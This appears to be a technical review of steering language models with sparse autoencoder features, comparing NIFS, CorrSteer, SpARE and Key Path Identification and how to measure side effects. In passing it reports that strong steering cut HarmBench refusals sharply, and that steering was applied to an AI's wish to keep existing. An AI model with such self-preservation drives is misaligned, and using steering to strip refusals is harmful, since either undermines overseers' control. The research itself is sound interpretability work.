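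*SAEBench* (2025) measured how an SAE's width affects how cleanly it isolates concepts. One test starts with a classifier that relies on an unwanted cue, such as a person's gender when predicting their profession. The researchers switch off the SAE features most responsible for the cue and check whether the classifier improves. As width grew from 4K to 65K features, most types of SAE did worse on this test, even when the researchers varied how many features they switched off.

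The exception was the Matryoshka SAE. Its training makes small subsets of the features reconstruct the activation on their own, so general features cannot leave gaps for specific ones to fill. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports less splitting and absorption with this design. *C²R* (2026) instead adds a training penalty for spreading one concept over several features. Both methods require training a new SAE, so they don't help an operator who has to use an existing one.

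### What adding many directions does

Decoder directions have length one, so the strengths and the cosines between directions determine the length of a summed steering vector v:

‖v‖² = Σ αᵢ² + Σ αᵢαⱼcᵢⱼ

Here αᵢ is the strength of feature i and cᵢⱼ is the cosine between directions i and j. The second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features.

If a steering vector combines one useful feature at strength 10 with 50 unrelated ones at strength 3, all perpendicular to one another, its squared length is 100 + 50 × 9 = 550. The vector is therefore 23.5 long, and its cosine with the useful direction is 10/23.5 ≈ 0.43. Each unrelated feature is less than a third as strong as the useful one, but the 50 together make up 82% of the squared length.

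If the 50 unrelated features overlap, with a cosine of 0.2 between each pair, the overlaps add 50 × 49 × 9 × 0.2 = 4,410 to the squared length. The vector's length becomes 70, and its cosine with the useful direction falls to 0.14. Random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. But features that rank highly on the same dataset can easily overlap more because they share something irrelevant, such as the format of the answers.

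In both cases the push along the useful direction is still 10. The other, noisy features add disturbance, and a model tolerates only so much. If the operator scales the second vector down to the length of the first, the useful push is diluted from 10 to about 3.3.

Near-copies cause the opposite problem, an overshoot. Five features at strength 10 with pairwise cosines of 0.5 have a summed squared length of 5 × 100 + 20 × 100 × 0.5 = 1,500, so the total push is about 39 when the operator meant 10. An overshoot of this size can break a model. When Cho and colleagues doubled all of CorrSteer's coefficients on Gemma-2-2B, the refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 60% to 7.5%, a result they describe as model collapse.

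Whether adding several copies of a feature overshoots depends on how the operator sets the coefficients. In the formal model of splitting in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), each part keeps the original feature's decoder direction and takes over the original's activation on a separate share of the inputs. Suppose the original always fires at 10 and splits into five equal parts. On any input only one part is active, and it contributes 10. An operator who adds all five at the level each reaches when active adds 50. If the operator instead sets each coefficient to the part's average over all examples, including those where the part is silent, each part gets 2 and the total is 10, matching the original.

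Mean activations, which most mass steering methods use in some form, therefore protect against overshoot within a layer, unlike strengths that the operator tunes one feature at a time. Mean activations do not protect against repetition across layers, because most of what the operator adds in layer 10 is still in the residual stream when the layer 11 edit adds a similar direction. SpARE's caps help because they prevent further additions once an earlier edit has raised a feature to its usual level. CorrSteer has no such cap, and Cho and colleagues suggest forcing its selected directions to be closer to perpendicular to reduce "redundant amplification across layers".

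Steering with several similar features together can also give a better direction than steering with one. Leask and colleagues describe an imaginary small SAE with features for three colours and three shapes, and a larger one with a feature for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square". The larger SAE needs only one active feature per object, but it has no feature for blue. If the colour and shape directions are all perpendicular to one another and contribute equally, the "blue square" direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with blue. Adding "blue circle" and "blue triangle" raises this to 0.87, because the blue parts add up while the three shapes point in different directions.

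The same applies to the five near-copies. If the part they share is blue, their sum has a cosine of 0.91 with blue, compared with 0.71 for a single copy. Once the operator scales the sum back to length 10, it pushes harder towards blue than any single copy does. This helps only if the operator wants the shared part. The 50 overlapping features in the earlier example also reinforced what they had in common, but that was irrelevant to the behaviour.

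### Selecting neighbours on purpose

Liu and colleagues tried to exploit this kind of overlap with NIFS (Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection). They first tested ordinary top-k selection on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, ranking features by the difference in mean activation or by the scores from SAIF, STA or SpARE. The tasks were knowledge conflicts on NQ-Swap, writing with positive sentiment, and detoxification (continuing a provocative prompt without toxic language).

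When Liu and colleagues increased k, the number of features edited, from 100 to 1,500 in steps of 100, success usually rose quickly at first and then levelled off or fell. No method kept improving with more features. The one apparent exception was Llama-2-7B with features ranked by mean difference. It reached very high detoxification scores, but they found that the model had collapsed into meaningless text, which is rarely toxic.

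Liu and colleagues also checked whether the ranking finds the best set of a given size. With k fixed at 100, they kept the top 50 features and drew the other 50 at random from ranks 50 to 150, repeating this 32 times. Some of these sets beat the top 100, which they take as direct evidence that better combinations exist. Better combinations probably do exist, but this evidence is weaker than they suggest, because even if all 32 sets were equally good, the best would score about two standard deviations above the average by luck. A convincing test would rerun the winning sets on new prompts.

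A third experiment compared each feature's decoder direction with a linear probe. Similarity to the probe fell quickly with rank, but a few low-ranked features were very similar to it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting and conclude that similarity to the probe is associated with steering effectiveness. However, the probe was trained on the same activations used to rank the features, and the experiment did not steer with these features individually, so it compares two correlational measures.

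NIFS can start from any of the four rankings. It takes the top 2k features as a pool and goes through them in ranked order. It puts each feature in a core set and selects that feature's β nearest neighbours in the pool by cosine similarity, stopping when core features and neighbours total k. With k = 100 and β = 3, this gives about 25 core features and 75 neighbours. NIFS then multiplies each neighbour's coefficient by its highest cosine with any core feature, so a neighbour whose highest cosine is 0.2 gets a fifth of its usual strength.

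NIFS's pool includes only the top 2k features in the ranking, so it cannot recover a useful feature ranked lower. Liu and colleagues found that enlarging the pool beyond that gave no further gain and sometimes did harm.

NIFS improved all 24 combinations of model, ranking and task in the main comparison, but by only 1.4 percentage points on average. On knowledge conflicts, the average gain was 1.0 point and the largest was 1.8. The differences were significant at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1) in 17 of the 24 cases. The largest gain overall, from 80.8% to 85.3%, came on detoxification with Llama-2-7B and mean-difference ranking, the combination that collapsed at larger k. This gain is the least trustworthy of the 24, although Liu and colleagues kept k at 100 there and their fluency score did not decline further. On the larger Gemma-3-12B, NIFS helped in 11 of 12 cases, by about one point on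 average.

A separate experiment on detoxification with Gemma-2-2B explains more about batch size. The table gives the percentage of non-toxic outputs for each ranking.

| Features used | Mean difference | SAIF | STA | SpARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-k | 68.6 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 70.4 |
| Ten times as many | 66.2 | 64.8 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Core features only | 65.6 | 64.6 | 64.1 | 68.6 |
| Core plus random features from the pool | 67.0 | 65.6 | 64.1 | 69.1 |
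| NIFS | 70.2 | 67.7 | 70.1 | 71.6 |

These numbers can only be compared with one another, because ordinary top-k selection with STA's score reaches 69.1% here but 73.7% in the main comparison, on the same model and task.

Using ten times as many features lowered the score for every ranking, by 1.4 to 3.3 points. Cutting the batch to its core also lowered the score, by 1.9 to 5.0 points, so a smaller batch was no better on this task. The most informative comparison is between NIFS and the core plus random features, because the two sets should be about the same size. NIFS scored 2.0 to 6.1 points higher, so it matters which features are added to the core.

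The paper also tests NIFS without the reduced weights for neighbours, but the labels on these results look wrong. The scores for ordinary top-k selection, labelled Gemma-2-2B, are identical to those for Llama-2-7B in the main comparison, except that the knowledge conflict and detoxification scores are swapped. If the results are for Llama-2-7B, selecting neighbours at full weight gained about 1.0 point over top-k, and reducing their weights added another 0.8.

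It is less clear that the neighbours are pieces of one split concept. Liu and colleagues list the neighbours of the top five features for detoxification. A feature for strong frustration or anger has related neighbours, such as one for profanity, but their cosine similarities to it are only about 0.2. The closest pair, at 0.54, is a feature for differing values in relationships and one for women's health issues in the workplace. A feature for medical test results has a neighbour for punctuation marks, at 0.44. Some of NIFS's gain may come from reinforcing a shared direction that the features' descriptions don't mention.

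### One feature, one per layer, or a pruned set

Cho and colleagues ran CorrSteer in three variants, which allow a comparison at a much smaller scale. The first steers with only the most strongly correlated feature in the whole model, the second uses the best feature from each of 25 layers, and the pruned variant keeps only those of the 25 that pass its single-feature validation test. The table gives average accuracy (or refusal rate, for HarmBench) on Gemma-2-2B.

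| Benchmark | Unsteered | One feature | One per layer | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.21 | 52.99 | 55.48 | 54.70 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 59.46 | 62.39 | 62.06 | 66.00 |
| BBQ, unambiguous questions | 75.38 | 75.70 | 76.53 | 76.48 |
| HarmBench | 46.61 | 46.61 | 73.75 | 66.08 |
| GSM8K | 54.44 | 53.63 | 40.34 | 53.10 |

On HarmBench, a single feature did not raise refusals, while the full set raised them by 27 points. On MMLU, the full set gained about four times as much as the single feature. On the ambiguous BBQ questions, 25 features did no better than one. Pruning kept 7 of the 25 features on BBQ and gained another four points, so several of the discarded features were probably hurting performance. Pruning lowered the MMLU score by 0.8 points, which is within the variation between runs.

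Pruning does not remove redundant features, and the results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that this matters. On MMLU, 24 of the 31 selected features passed the test, yet steering with all 24 gave 61.73% accuracy, against 61.51% for the single best feature and 61.41% without steering. Either the features mostly repeat one another, or many passed by chance, since any rise in validation accuracy was enough to pass. On MMLU-Pro, only 5 of the 31 passed, and steering with those five raised accuracy from 32.1% to 35.1%, slightly more than steering with all 31 did.

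Zhang and colleagues found even stronger evidence against editing features in large batches. On knowledge conflicts, some single features corrected more answers than SpARE's whole batch.

### Which tests tell the cases apart

Editing more features can dilute the useful steering effect, push it too far, duplicate it or strengthen it, and a single success rate doesn't show which of these has happened.

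Plotting success against k shows whether a batch is too large only if the operator retunes the steering strength at each k. Suppose success falls as k grows from 20 to 100. If a lower strength restores it, the extra features had made the total edit too large. If no strength restores it, the extra features were diluting the useful ones or pushing in a harmful direction.

Wang and colleagues plotted success against the number of features for SAE-RSV, their repaired steering vector. The curve covers one behaviour, an AI's wish to keep existing. Success was low with five features or fewer, peaked at about 15 to 20 and then declined. SAIF's curve for French translation also peaked at 15. SAE-RSV averages the decoder directions it adds, and the average of 20 perpendicular directions is only 0.22 times as long as a single one, so part of the decline may come from a shorter steering vector. With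 only 50 test questions, a few changed answers could also move the peak.

If random sets drawn from the top 2k features do as well as the top k, the order of the ranking contains little information at that depth. With a few hundred random subsets, an operator can also measure a feature's effect when it is edited together with others, by comparing the average score of the subsets that contain it with the average of those that don't. NIFS's 32 subsets are too few to do this precisely for 100 candidates.

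The most direct test of what each feature contributes is to remove one at a time from the full batch. This takes about as many answers as testing each feature alone. If removing a feature raises success, that feature is interfering with the others. If a feature has no effect alone but removing it lowers success, it works only in combination with others.

This test can make redundant features look useless. Suppose the model switches to the passage once the push reaches 5, and five copies of one feature supply 2 each. Removing any one copy leaves a push of 8 and changes nothing, so all five look useless, but deleting all five destroys the effect. An operator can avoid this mistake by removing one feature, keeping it out, and testing the remaining ones again. In this example, the operator could safely remove two copies, but removing a third would reduce the push to 4 and the steering would fail.

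A quicker method is to group features whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity and remove each group in turn. The similarity threshold depends on the SAE. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for their SAEs on GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope. If removing a group lowers success but removing any one member doesn't, the members are redundant, and the operator can try replacing the group with its best member at a higher strength. If removing single members also lowers success, the members together contribute something that none of them supplies alone.

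## Key Path Identification: replacing a large batch with about ten features

Zhang and colleagues try to find the few features in a batch that produce most of the steering effect. They steer with candidate features one at a time and record which other features become more active. Their method, Key Path Identification (KPI), selects 8 to 15 features, while SpARE edits 401 on Gemma-2-9B. KPI scored higher than SpARE in all six of their main comparisons, but it also used different layers, a different steering strength and a different kind of edit.

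### Single features against the whole batch

Zhang and colleagues began by selecting features on Gemma-2-9B by mutual information, the score SpARE uses. They call a feature positive if it is more active on average when the model follows the passage than when it doesn't. In layers 30 and 31, they steered with each positive feature alone on a development set of 200 questions and counted how many unfaithful answers changed to the passage's answer. They then compared these counts with the result of steering with all the layer's positive features at once, as SpARE does.

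Most features corrected few answers, but a small number corrected many more, and some of these beat the whole batch. In layer 30, the most useful feature ranked below weak ones. SpARE's published selection has 31 passage features in layer 30 and 33 in layer 31, so a batch of that size can easily be mostly features that do little by themselves.

Zhang and colleagues steered much more strongly with the single features than SpARE does with the batch, so the comparison is not quite equal. They steered with each single feature at twice its largest recorded activation, while SpARE raises a feature towards its mean activation and multiplies the change by three. If a feature's mean is 10 and its maximum is 60, SpARE adds at most 30 and the single-feature test adds 120. Some features that look weak in the batch, and the batch as a whole, might therefore have more effect at a higher strength.

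Picking the best of about 30 features on 200 questions also overstates that feature's success rate. If 30 features each had a true success rate of 40%, the luckiest would typically score about 14 answers above the average. The expected margin is somewhat smaller here because all the features face the same questions. A narrow win over the batch could be luck, but chance is unlikely to explain a few features correcting far more answers than the rest.

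### Features that a stronger feature raises

Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak features rank so high because the earlier-layer features that activate a strong feature also activate others that have little effect on the answer. All of these features are active when the model follows the passage, so they all get high mutual information.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives an approximation for how this happens. Steering with a decoder direction d at strength α changes the activation of a later feature j by about

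Δzⱼ ≈ α (gⱼ · d)

Here gⱼ is the gradient of feature j's activation, the direction in which a small push to the residual stream raises j fastest. If gⱼ · d is 0.3 and α is 10, feature j rises by about 3. A layer has tens of thousands of features, and some will have a positive dot product with d whether or not they matter to the behaviour. The formula holds only for small pushes, and Duan uses it just to motivate the experiments.

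In those experiments, Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and counted how many common features in a later layer changed by more than a small threshold. In GPT-2-small, features whose decoder directions lay close to many others tended to change more later-layer features (rank correlation 0.47). In Llama-3.1-8B, the best single predictor was the size of the feature's direct effect on the output scores (0.46). Crowding among directions is therefore only one source of by-products.

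*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) measures the effect of steering by comparing SAE activations on the steered and unsteered model's outputs. In one hand-picked example, steering with a feature related to months had significant effects only on other features. Such a feature may steer well while a correlation ranking attributes part of its effect to the features it raises.

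By-product features can also be copies of features in earlier layers. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) reports groups of features that simply pass from layer to layer, probably through the residual stream, and take up entries in each SAE without adding new information. An operator who selects features separately in neighbouring layers can therefore select the same feature several times.

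### How KPI chooses its features

KPI starts from the mutual information ranking, computed separately in each layer. Zhang and colleagues take the top 10 positive features from each layer they use. This gives 190 candidates on Gemma-2-9B (layers 18 to 36), 100 on Llama-3-8B (layers 14 to 23), and 140 on Llama-3.1-8B (layers 14 to 27).

They then steer with each candidate u alone on 10 questions. In the steered layer and every later layer in the range, they measure how much each feature v rises on average:

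Δ(u → v) = mean over questions of [activation of v with u steered − activation of v without steering]

In each layer, they note the five features with the largest increases, out of all 131,072. If any of the five is also a candidate, they draw an arrow from u to it. The result is a graph in which an arrow means "steering with this feature strongly raises that one". The number of arrows pointing to a feature is its in-degree:

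in-degree of v = number of candidates u with an arrow u → v

Zhang and colleagues rank all candidates by in-degree and treat the top ones as key features. They reason that a feature with a high in-degree is a bottleneck where the effects of many positive features meet. In their view, a feature with a low in-degree may be a weak one that correlation picked by mistake, or it may work by activating good features in later layers. We cannot tell these cases apart from the ranking alone.

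Zhang and colleagues next steer with each of the top-ranked features alone, this time on 200 questions, and take the layer of the most effective one as the key layer. KPI keeps the top-ranked features in the key layer and earlier layers, and discards those in later layers. An edit in the key layer already affects the layers after it, so editing later features as well would mostly repeat its effect. They also use the single-feature results to decide how many features to keep.

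The edit is simpler than SpARE's. At the last token of the prompt, KPI adds each feature's decoder direction at a fixed strength, which is the feature's largest recorded activation times a coefficient shared by all features. It has no caps and subtracts nothing. Zhang and colleagues tuned the coefficient for each model and dataset, choosing values between 0.9 and 1.5. They sometimes chose a value below the best-scoring one because the best one did worse in their checks for side effects.

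### Two biases in counting arrows

Features in later layers can receive more arrows than features in earlier ones. In Gemma-2-9B, a feature in layer 18 can receive arrows only from the 10 candidates in that layer, while a feature in layer 28 can receive them from 110 and one in layer 36 from all 190. If candidates filled all five places every time, the average in-degree would be 5 in layer 18, 55 in layer 28 and 95 in layer 36.

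Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that later layers naturally have higher in-degrees. They rely on the key layer to solve this problem, but choosing one only removes the layers after it. The layers just before it still have an advantage over earlier ones. No feature from layers 18 to 22 appears in the final sets for Gemma-2-9B. That may be because the choice between passage and memory happens in later layers, or because features that early have too few incoming arrows to be selected. An easy check would be to divide each feature's in-degree by the number of candidates that could have pointed to it.

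The second bias favours features with large activations, because KPI compares raw increases. A rise of 5 is small for a feature that usually fires at 80 but large for one that usually fires at 4. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) divides each change by the affected feature's standard deviation so that features with large activations don't dominate. Zhang and colleagues considered counting how often a feature fires instead, but rejected this because some features already fire on nearly every question, so their counts could hardly increase.

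### A graph of five features

An invented example shows what each step contributes. Suppose we have selected five candidate features by mutual information, and steering with each one gives the arrows and results below.

| Feature | Layer | Arrows point to | In-degree | Answers corrected alone, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | B, C, E | 0 | 60 |
| B | 27 | C, E | 1 | 70 |
| C | 28 | E | 2 | 110 |
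| D | 28 | E | 0 | 5 |
| E | 29 | none | 4 | 20 |

Ranked by in-degree, the features are E, C, B, then A and D. Suppose the operator keeps the top three and steers with each one alone. C corrects the most answers, so its layer, 28, becomes the key layer. The operator drops E because it is in a later layer, and uses B and C for the final edit.

The method has discarded D, a noisy feature that correlation had selected, but also A, which corrects 60 answers by itself. A is in the earliest layer, so no other candidate could have pointed to it. Leaving A out may make little difference, since steering with A works at least partly by raising B and C, but the graph doesn't show how much of A's effect would remain.

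E is a by-product, and it has the highest in-degree in the graph because every other feature raises it. It was removed only because it comes after the key layer. If E had been in layer 27 with several arrows pointing to it, it would have ranked high and might have stayed. Counting incoming arrows cannot distinguish a by-product from a feature that other features raise and that also drives the answer. Steering one feature at a time can, because E corrects few answers when steered alone.

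### What the search costs and what it keeps

Building the graph for Gemma-2-9B took 3.89 hours on one Nvidia A100 graphics card, excluding the tests on 200 questions and the tuning of the strength. Steering with the candidates of layer 18 took 26 minutes and those of layer 36 less than two, because a candidate in an early layer affects more layers. The usual alternative is to trace influences backwards from the model's output. Zhang and colleagues avoided this because it takes a lot of computation for long passages and usually produces a graph that fits only one prompt.

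They also checked whether 10 questions are enough to draw the graph. With 200 questions, 11 of the top 15 features stayed the same on Gemma-2-9B, and 13 of 15 on Llama-3-8B. The broad pattern is stable, though about a quarter of the Gemma set depends on the sample.

KPI also needs an SAE for every layer in a continuous range. Zhang and colleagues found no suitable set of SAEs for models with 70 billion parameters or more, and training one would have cost too much.

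The table summarises the final sets. The last column counts the features that KPI selected on both datasets.

| Model | Key layer, both datasets | Macnoise: features (layers) | NQ-Swap: features (layers) | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 28 | 8 (24–28) | 11 (23–28) | 6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 10 (16–18) | 15 (15–18) | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 10 (18–23) | 10 (19–23) | 3 |

For each model, the two datasets led to the same key layer. If the choice of the best single feature were mostly luck, the key layer would probably have differed between datasets. The individual features are less consistent on Llama-3.1-8B, where only 3 of 10 appear in both sets.

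On Gemma-2-9B, KPI selects six features from layers 23 to 25 in the NQ-Swap set and three in the Macnoise set. All of them appear in the list of passage features that Zhao and colleagues published for SpARE, so in these layers KPI cut SpARE's batch down to a few features. The other five features in each set come from layers 26 to 28, which SpARE doesn't edit.

### Accuracy on knowledge conflicts

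Zhang and colleagues tested on sets of 200 questions that the unsteered model had answered from memory despite the altered passage. A language model, Qwen3-14B, judged whether the steered answer matched the passage. The unsteered scores are slightly above zero because the judge's verdicts vary.

They compared KPI with SpARE, STA, in-context learning (ICL) and context-aware decoding (CAD). CAD runs the model with and without the passage and amplifies the difference in its output probabilities. The table gives the percentage of answers corrected, and the spread where it helps in judging the difference between methods.

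| Model and dataset | Unsteered | ICL | CAD | STA | SpARE | KPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NQ-Swap | 0.3 | 22.8 | 8.2 | 61.2 | 68.8 ± 2.0 | 72.8 ± 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Swap | 0.0 | 16.0 | 14.7 | 24.0 | 48.8 ± 1.2 | 50.7 ± 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, NQ-Swap | 0.7 | 13.7 | 11.5 | 31.7 | 69.5 ± 1.5 | 79.3 ± 0.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, Macnoise | 2.3 | 9.8 | 16.8 | 47.2 | 55.7 ± 2.8 | 63.8 ± 3.2 |
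| Llama-3.1-8B, Macnoise | 2.7 | 15.5 | 14.8 | 38.3 | 54.3 ± 3.3 | 58.5 ± 5.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Macnoise | 2.5 | 7.5 | 17.0 | 14.8 | 43.0 ± 6.5 | 75.8 ± 5.6 |

KPI has the highest score in every row, and even SpARE scores at least three times as high as ICL in the same row. The model had already failed to follow the passage on these questions, so adding a few examples to the prompt only occasionally got it to do so. The STA scores are weaker evidence against that method, because Zhang and colleagues applied it in the layers they used for SpARE, although its designers edit a single layer. They also had to raise its strength to 20 and 65 on Gemma-2-9B.

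All the SAE methods did worse on NQ-Swap with Llama-3.1-8B than with the other models. Zhang and colleagues found the same drop when they steered with the selected features one at a time. They conclude that the individual features, and so the quality of the SAE, limit performance.

The paper also compared KPI's eight features on Gemma-2-9B with each of the eight alone. The whole set did better than any single feature, and the average single feature was much stronger than in the original test on layers 30 and 31. This is good evidence that the features work together, but the paper does not remove them one by one, so it doesn't show whether all eight are necessary. The single features also shared one strength coefficient, so the best one might come closer to the full set if its strength were tuned separately.

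### The 18 per cent

The paper's headline result is an average relative improvement of 18% over the best mass steering baseline. Averaged over the six rows, SpARE scores 56.7% and KPI 66.8%, a difference of 10.1 percentage points, or about 18% of SpARE's score.

More than half of the total gain comes from one row, Macnoise with Gemma-2-9B, where accuracy rises from 43.0% to 75.8%. Without this row, average accuracy rises from 59.4% to 65.0%, a gain of 5.6 points, or about 9% in relative terms. In three of the other five rows, the gain is between 1.8 and 4.2 points, which is close to the variation between runs. The gains are clearer on NQ-Swap with Gemma-2-9B (9.8 points) and Macnoise with Llama-3-8B (8.2 points).

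The 43.0% for SpARE looks low next to the original results. Zhao and colleagues used SpARE to raise Gemma-2-9B's share of passage answers on all Macnoise questions from 59.3% to 88.0%. SpARE must therefore have corrected at least 28.7 of the 40.7 points that the unsteered model missed, or about 70%. The same calculation for Llama-3-8B on Macnoise gives at least 75%, while Zhang and colleagues report 55.7%.

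The two tests are not equivalent. The model's misses in the original test include answers that came from neither source or differed from the target only in wording, and steering may correct these more easily. On NQ-Swap the discrepancy is in the opposite direction, since the original test gives a lower bound of about 51% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 69.5% in the newer test. But most of KPI's advantage comes from the row where the baseline falls furthest short of its earlier performance.

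Zhang and colleagues attribute the low score to SpARE's choice of layers. They argue that the effect of a whole batch is a poor guide to which layers matter, because the noisy features hide the contribution of the good ones. That is plausible, but it means part of the gain comes from editing layers 26 to 28, where SpARE could also be run. The paper does not report that experiment.

### Transfer to FaithEval

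A method tuned on simple substitutions may fail on more natural conflicts. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the counterfactual part of FaithEval, a benchmark whose passages are written from scratch to support a false answer. They reused the features and strengths from NQ-Swap or Macnoise and applied them to every question, including those where the model already followed the passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

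| Model | Unsteered | SpARE, NQ-Swap settings | SpARE, Macnoise settings | KPI, NQ-Swap settings | KPI, Macnoise settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51.7 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 58.1 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 13.1 | 11.1 | 60.9 | 60.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.0 | 50.6 | 60.4 | 60.5 | 61.4 |

KPI scored 6 to 13 points higher than the unsteered model in all six settings. SpARE scored lower than the unsteered model in five of the six. On the two Llama models it scored 29 to 37 points lower, so it must have turned many correct answers into wrong ones.

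This result is stronger evidence for the smaller set than the headline result, because an operator may also tune on one dataset and deploy on another. The cause is still unclear, however. A batch with many irrelevant features could do this kind of damage, but so could a useful batch at too high a strength. Running SpARE at several lower strengths on FaithEval would help to distinguish these two explanations.

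The exception was Gemma-2-9B with Macnoise settings, where SpARE scored 60.4% and KPI 61.4%. With the same model and settings, KPI led by 33 points on Macnoise itself. If SpARE's batch were as badly chosen as that gap suggests, it should have transferred poorly.

### How the selected features work

Zhang and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the model's attention. An attention head moves information from one token to another, and its attention score for a token measures how much it draws on that token. The researchers steered Gemma-2-9B with one feature at a time and measured how the scores changed for the answer tokens in the passage.

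A key feature in layer 28 raised attention to the answer tokens in most heads of the next key layer. A strong feature in layer 24 had the same effect there, but in layer 25, the layer directly after the edit, it lowered attention scores in many more heads. A feature with high mutual information and a weak steering effect produced smaller increases and more decreases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that some features make the model attend to the answer directly, while others first activate later features that do so.

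This account is based on one representative feature of each kind. Attention and corrected answers rise together in the measurements, but this doesn't show that the attention causes the correction. A researcher could test for causation by steering with the key feature while holding the attention scores at their unsteered values. If the answers no longer changed, the extra attention would be necessary for the effect.

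In the second analysis, Zhang and colleagues compared decoder directions to find the feature in each other layer most similar to the key feature in layer 28. Features in adjacent layers were highly similar to it, and both the similarity and the steering effect tended to fall with distance. When they added the key feature's own direction to the residual stream in earlier layers, the effect was comparable to adding it in layer 28. They estimate that the pattern mainly forms and works in layers 26 to 29.

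An arrow between two similar features in neighbouring layers may only show that the residual stream carried the added direction forward and the next layer's SAE encoded it as a feature with a different index. Steering all the features along a key path may then partly add the same direction several times. In that case, some of the improvement over steering a single feature would come from stronger steering, not from interaction between different features.

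In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) build whole graphs from such similarities. Without using any data, they link each feature to the one with the most similar decoder direction in the preceding layer and its components. They tested the links by steering Gemma-2-2B. To suppress a theme such as advanced physics, editing linked features across layers worked better than editing only the features they started from. To promote a theme, editing all the layers up to a given point usually made the theme stronger but could make the text less coherent. These results agree with KPI's finding that features before the key layer help.

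However, cosine similarity misses many important links. Droste and colleagues studied links between neighbouring layers in the small model Pythia-160M. Each link joins a feature already in the residual stream, a feature in the layer's update, and the target feature they produce together. They removed the update feature and called the link strong if the target changed by at least two standard deviations. In 88.0% of the 38,125 strong links, the target's cosine similarity with each of the other two features was below 0.7.

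The result was weaker on the larger Gemma-3-4B, where they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked links. By the same standard, 53.6% of the strong links had low similarity, and only 18.9% did when the threshold was 0.4. So decoder similarity can help find near-copies but can't rule out influence. KPI avoids this weakness because it draws arrows from the measured effects of steering. Zhang and colleagues use cosines only afterwards, to explain one feature. They too think features in more distant layers activate the key feature through more complex computations.

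### What else differs between KPI and SpARE

The two methods edit different sets of layers on every model. On Llama-3.1-8B, SpARE edits layers 13 to 16 and KPI edits layers 18 to 23. On Llama-3-8B, they overlap only in layers 15 and 16. Comparing feature selection alone would require running both methods on the same layers.

The two methods also edit features differently, and the papers' findings seem to contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues found that neither adding features without removing others nor editing by fixed amounts worked. KPI adds fixed amounts and removes nothing, yet it beats the full version of SpARE. Zhang and colleagues say that removing features was less effective and harder to control in their early trials, and that the success of adding alone suggests the gain comes mainly from how features are selected.

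One explanation is better selection, because without noisy features there may be less damage for removal to offset. Another is the strength of the push. KPI pushes the main feature in layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B by 54, which is 0.9 times its largest recorded activation of 60.3. A push based on mean activations would probably be much smaller. Testing KPI's features and SpARE's features with each method's edit, and retuning the strength for each of the four runs, would separate the explanations.

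The contribution of the graph is also uncertain. KPI tests its top-ranked features on 200 questions, and those tests decide the key layer and influence how many features remain. Zhang and colleagues do not compare KPI with a simpler method that skips the graph and keeps the candidates that correct the most answers on their own. On Gemma-2-9B, this method would require testing 190 candidates on 200 questions each, or 38,000 short answers. If it did as well as KPI, the gain would come from testing features by intervention, and the graph's arrows would add nothing. If it did worse, the graph would have found features that help only in combination.

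Finally, KPI inherits the ranking it sets out to correct. A feature that ranks 11th in its layer by mutual information never becomes a candidate, however well it would steer. Zhang and colleagues varied the cutoff and counted corrected answers:

| Candidates per layer | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Macnoise | 148 | 150 | 140 | 146 | 135 |
| Llama-3-8B, NQ-Swap | 114 | 141 | 139 | 136 | 132 |

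With five candidates per layer instead of ten, Llama-3-8B corrected 27 fewer answers, so mutual information had ranked some useful features between 6th and 10th. With 30, both models did somewhat worse than with ten. If in-degree reliably separated strong features from weak ones, a larger pool would give KPI more good features to find and would not lower the score. The drop is modest, but it suggests that the graph filters out only some of the noise and that the results still depend partly on the correlation ranking. Liu and colleagues report the same dependence for NIFS, which finds few useful neighbours when the features it starts from have little to do with the task.

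## Measuring precision and side effects

KPI corrected more answers than SpARE while editing far fewer features, but that comparison covers only questions the model originally got wrong. The same edit might also spoil answers that were already right, weaken the model's arithmetic or make it refuse harmless requests. Steering is precise if it changes only the wanted behaviour, so measuring precision means checking for unwanted changes.

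### What to measure

Five tests, each run with and without steering, catch most side effects. The table shows how they apply to a model steered to rely on a passage rather than its memory.

| Measure | Example of a test | Problem it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the target | Conflict questions the model had answered from memory | The edit doesn't work |
| Answers that should not change | Questions where passage and memory agree | The edit spoils correct answers |
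| General ability | MMLU for knowledge, GSM8K for arithmetic | The model loses unrelated skills |
| Fluency | Ratings of freely written text | The output has broken down but still scores well, for example as harmless |
| Refusals of harmless requests | The safe prompts in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process | The model refuses indiscriminately |

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out that a test can reveal a side effect only if it gives the model a chance to show it. An arithmetic benchmark, for example, will not reveal that a model has started to flatter its users. The study therefore measures how 67 behaviours respond as the steering strength rises, after finding how strongly each direction can be steered before the text degrades. The results form a matrix with one row per steered behaviour and one column per affected behaviour. Positive entries mean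 that steering amplified the affected behaviour, and negative entries mean that steering suppressed it.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built a suite of 15 metrics called SteerScope. They compute the damage on each side-effect metric as

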